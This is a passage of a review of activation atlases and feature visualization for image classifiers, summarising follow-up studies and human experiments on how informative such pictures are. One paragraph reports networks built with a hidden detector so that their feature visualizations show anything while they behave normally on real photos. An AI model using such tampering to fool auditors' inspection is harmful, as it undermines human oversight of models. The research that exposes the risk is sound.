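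They wanted to use such distances to find neurons that had learned something odd. As a test, they trained a network on 200 classes of ordinary photos plus the ten handwritten digits, and checked whether standard outlier-detection algorithms could pick out the digit outputs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance behind their published map scored 0.76 on average, slightly worse than the 0.80 for plain correlation between neurons' activations on real images. A variant that compares neurons two at a time scored 0.89. In three widely used ImageNet classifiers, the outliers included what appear to be detectors for watermarks in Chinese or Latin script, the sort of shortcut that a classifier's users would want to know about. The drawback is that a neuron responding to several unrelated things still gets only one point on the map. The original atlas doesn't have this problem,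 because it maps combinations of neurons.

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, map why a single feature is active or inactive. Their "feature attribution atlas" starts from 100,000 ImageNet photos. For each photo, they multiply every activation in an earlier layer by its gradient, as in the attribution formula, but list the products instead of summing them. Positive entries excite the feature and negative entries inhibit it. They keep the 10,000 photos with the largest entries overall, then follow the original atlas method of UMAP, a grid, averages and feature visualization. The border of each cell shows how strongly its picture activates the feature.

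Hamblin and colleagues use atlases to explain inhibition. InceptionV1 sets negative activations to zero, so inhibiting a feature that is already inactive has no effect. Inhibition matters when a photo excites and inhibits the feature at the same time. From visual inspection of the atlas for one mixed3b feature, the researchers conclude that inhibition keeps the feature's response moderate in the region where excitation and inhibition meet. They also warn that a network can store more features than it has neurons, so unrelated features overlap. This overlap can cause a photo unrelated to the feature to both excite and inhibit it.

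### Averages on a flat map

Gilboa and Gur-Ari, and Hamblin and colleagues, both kept the atlas's method of averaging the activation vectors in each grid cell. Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019), in *TopoAct*, object that this "may introduce errors", because projecting the vectors to two dimensions distorts which ones are neighbors.

Suppose that in a layer with two neurons, one photo produces the activation vector (1, 0), another produces (0, 1), and the flat map puts both in the same cell. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which may not match any activation that a real photo produces. The atlas's optimization then favors an image that blends the two. With n = 4, an image whose activations are (1, 0) scores 0.125 against this average, while an equally strong blend, (0.71, 0.71), scores 0.71. The cosine term, which is meant to keep the picture faithful to its target, therefore pushes the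 picture toward a hybrid of two things that may never occur together. Averaging is harmless when a cell's vectors are already similar, so the extent of the problem depends on how often cells mix dissimilar ones.

Rathore and colleagues group activation vectors in their original space instead of on a flat map. They take one vector from each of 300,000 ImageNet photos and sort the vectors by length, which reflects how strongly the neurons fired overall. They divide the range of lengths into 70 overlapping bands and, within each band, group vectors that lie close together. Each group becomes a node in a graph. A line joins two nodes if they share vectors, which can happen because the bands overlap. Branches in the graph may mark places where the network starts to treat things differently.

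In mixed4c, for example, Rathore and colleagues found a node of 381 vectors whose top classes were "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig". From there the graph splits into one branch of animal legs and another of human faces. The grouping makes some sense, because the photos of rugby players and elephants include both. When the researchers marked the same vectors on UMAP and t-SNE maps, with settings close to those of the original atlas, the points were scattered across the whole map and the split was invisible. A simpler projection of the vectors in and around the two branches did show it. This is decent evidence that a flat map can hide real structure.

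TopoAct still draws one picture for the average of each group. The grouping algorithm joins points through chains of close neighbors, so the two ends of a long chain could be quite different. The graph also depends on several settings, and Rathore and colleagues warn that users may adjust them until they see what they want. Carter and colleagues had rejected clustering because its pictures looked worse to them. TopoAct doesn't settle whether they were right to reject it, since it doesn't measure how badly an atlas's cells mix unlike vectors. A researcher could measure this fairly easily by comparing each vector in a cell with the cell's average in the original space.

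### What people learn from the pictures

Even a perfect average is useful only if its picture tells people what the network responds to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether such pictures do this for InceptionV1, using the visualization method that the atlas builds on. Ten people looked at images that activated a neuron strongly and others that activated it least, then predicted which of two new photos would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With natural images from the dataset, they were right 92% of the time, and were also faster and more confident.

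Borowski and colleagues had intended the dataset examples only as a baseline. The examples and the test images are both photos, which could be seen as an unfair advantage. The researchers reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles real photos, which seems right for an image classifier.

An atlas cell gives its viewer less information, just one picture and no contrasting images. A second experiment, with 23 people, included a similar condition in which they saw a single strongly activating image. They were right about 65% of the time when the image was synthetic and 73% when it was a photo. Experts did no better than lay people. In the first experiment, results also did not differ significantly between neurons chosen for their clear visualizations and neurons chosen at random. That is mildly reassuring about hand-picked examples, although ten participants are too few to rule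 out a modest effect.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, presented by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, tested whether synthetic images are better than photos at showing what causes a neuron to fire. The researchers took a photo that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. People who know what the neuron responds to should be able to tell which copy activates it more.

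The researchers recruited 50 people online for each of five conditions:

| Images that people saw first | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic visualizations | 67% |
| Dataset examples | 67% |
| Both kinds together | 67% |
| Dataset examples, blurred except for the key area | 66% |
| None | 60% |

Synthetic visualizations therefore helped a little, but no more than ordinary photos did. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave the right answer 63% of the time, without any knowledge of the neuron. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored 69% with synthetic images and 73% with dataset examples, so careless participants probably don't explain the result. The task was crude, since a square of fixed size can't precisely isolate something like an eye. Even so, it was designed to test whether synthetic images reveal causes better than photos do, and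 the results didn't support that claim.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network processes feature visualizations the way it processes photos. They visualized the output neurons of an unmodified InceptionV1 and ran the resulting images back through the network. If a visualization of "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats in photos, it should activate roughly the same neurons as those photos do. On a scale where two photos of the same class score 1 and photos of different classes score 0, the similarity between visualizations and photos of the same class was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

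This finding doesn't carry over directly to atlases. Geirhos and colleagues visualized whole classes at the end of the network, whereas most atlas pictures are optimized to match an activation vector in the middle. If the optimization succeeds, the picture's activations at that layer resemble the target by construction. The picture could still produce them in an unusual way, through textures in the early layers that real photos don't have.

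The same researchers also built networks designed to defeat feature visualization. They added a small detector that distinguishes photos from images that are being optimized, and used it to switch each output neuron between two behaviors. The visualizations could then show anything, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on real photos fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Such tampering would matter if an outside auditor wanted to use visualizations to inspect a model that someone else built, but nobody has reason to suspect it in InceptionV1.

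Finally, they proved that without strong assumptions about the network, no way of reading feature visualizations is guaranteed to predict a neuron's other activations better than always guessing the midpoint between its highest and lowest. A feature visualization approximates the input that activates a neuron most, and knowing a function's highest and lowest points reveals little about its other values. Two neurons could respond most strongly to the same image and still respond differently to almost everything else. The theorem covers the worst case, and trained networks are evidently more predictable than that, since Borowski and colleagues' participants predicted real activations from synthetic images quite well.

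Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and always combining them with other evidence such as dataset examples. "Activation Atlases" already followed the first part of this advice in its baseball test, which used the atlas only to choose the picture and the classifier's output to check whether it worked. Its walkthrough of mixed4c relies much more on the visualizations themselves.

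Defenders of feature visualization usually say that nobody meant it to replace dataset examples, and Olah and colleagues had recommended using the two together. Bykov and colleagues give a case where the synthetic image is clearly better. One neuron in CLIP seems to respond to *Star Wars*, but ImageNet has no pictures from the films, so the ImageNet photos that activate the neuron most are misleading. The synthetic image still shows the theme. Dataset examples are limited by what the dataset contains, which is a good reason to keep both. But people in the 2021 experiment who saw both kinds of image did no better than those who saw only one, so using both probably helps in unusual cases like this rather than in everyday use.

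All of these experiments tested visualizations of single neurons or classes, not whole atlases. Atlas pictures might be more informative, since they show combinations of neurons. In Gilboa and Gur-Ari's wide networks, pictures of individual neurons were unreadable, but the atlas pictures looked like digits. Atlas pictures might also be less informative, because each one represents an average. A simple, direct test would be to show people one cell and ask which of two image patches belongs in it.

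An atlas has the advantage of sampling ordinary activations from random photos, while the usual ways of describing neurons concentrate on the strongest activations. However, it then draws each activation as an image optimized to match it strongly. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, asked people to check short text descriptions of neurons against images from the whole range of activation. Even for the best method, which was the only one designed to explain the full range, the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept was only about 0.2.

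### From combinations to parts

Carter and colleagues had suspected that matrix factorization could recover the parts an atlas leaves out. Dey, Taylor and colleagues tried several such methods in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020). They sampled a million activation vectors, as the atlas article had, but objected that flattening them to two dimensions loses "a great deal of information". They looked instead for directions along which the activations vary most informatively, and drew a series of pictures along each one. They regarded the atlas article's paths from few fruits to many, or from one person to a crowd, as examples of such directions found by hand.

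To see which method could be trusted, Dey and colleagues built an artificial layer of 28 stripe detectors that differed in three known properties: stripe width, angle, and the order of light and dark. Independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of one another, recovered all three. Principal component analysis, a more common method, missed the angle. Non-negative matrix factorization, which allows only positive amounts of each part, found none of them. Independent component analysis also found every property they expected from earlier studies in the first two layers of InceptionV1. But these layers detect little more than edges and colors, and they expected the later layers, which the atlas was meant to explain, to be much harder.

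From 2020, three of the five atlas authors, Carter, Schubert and Olah, also helped write a series of Distill articles about circuits, which are small groups of connected neurons that together compute something, such as whether an image contains a curve. An atlas shows that a layer represents curves or fur, while a circuit is supposed to explain how earlier neurons produce that representation. Their move to circuits fits the limits they had described in 2019, though Carter was still making atlases of CLIP for work published in 2021.

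Sparse autoencoders take the search for parts further. These small networks learn to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large, reusable set. In 2023 a team at the AI company Anthropic that included Carter and Olah trained some on the activations of a small language model and used UMAP to map the directions they found. The map was still flat, but each point stood for one direction instead of a whole activation vector. In this respect it is closer to Bykov and colleagues' map of neurons than to the original atlas.

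Researchers have also used the methods with other software. The original notebook uses Lucid, a library for the TensorFlow framework. Dey and colleagues used Lucent, its counterpart for PyTorch, in 2020, and Hamblin and colleagues used PyTorch with another library, Faccent. Drawing an atlas of a newer network therefore doesn't require the 2019 code.
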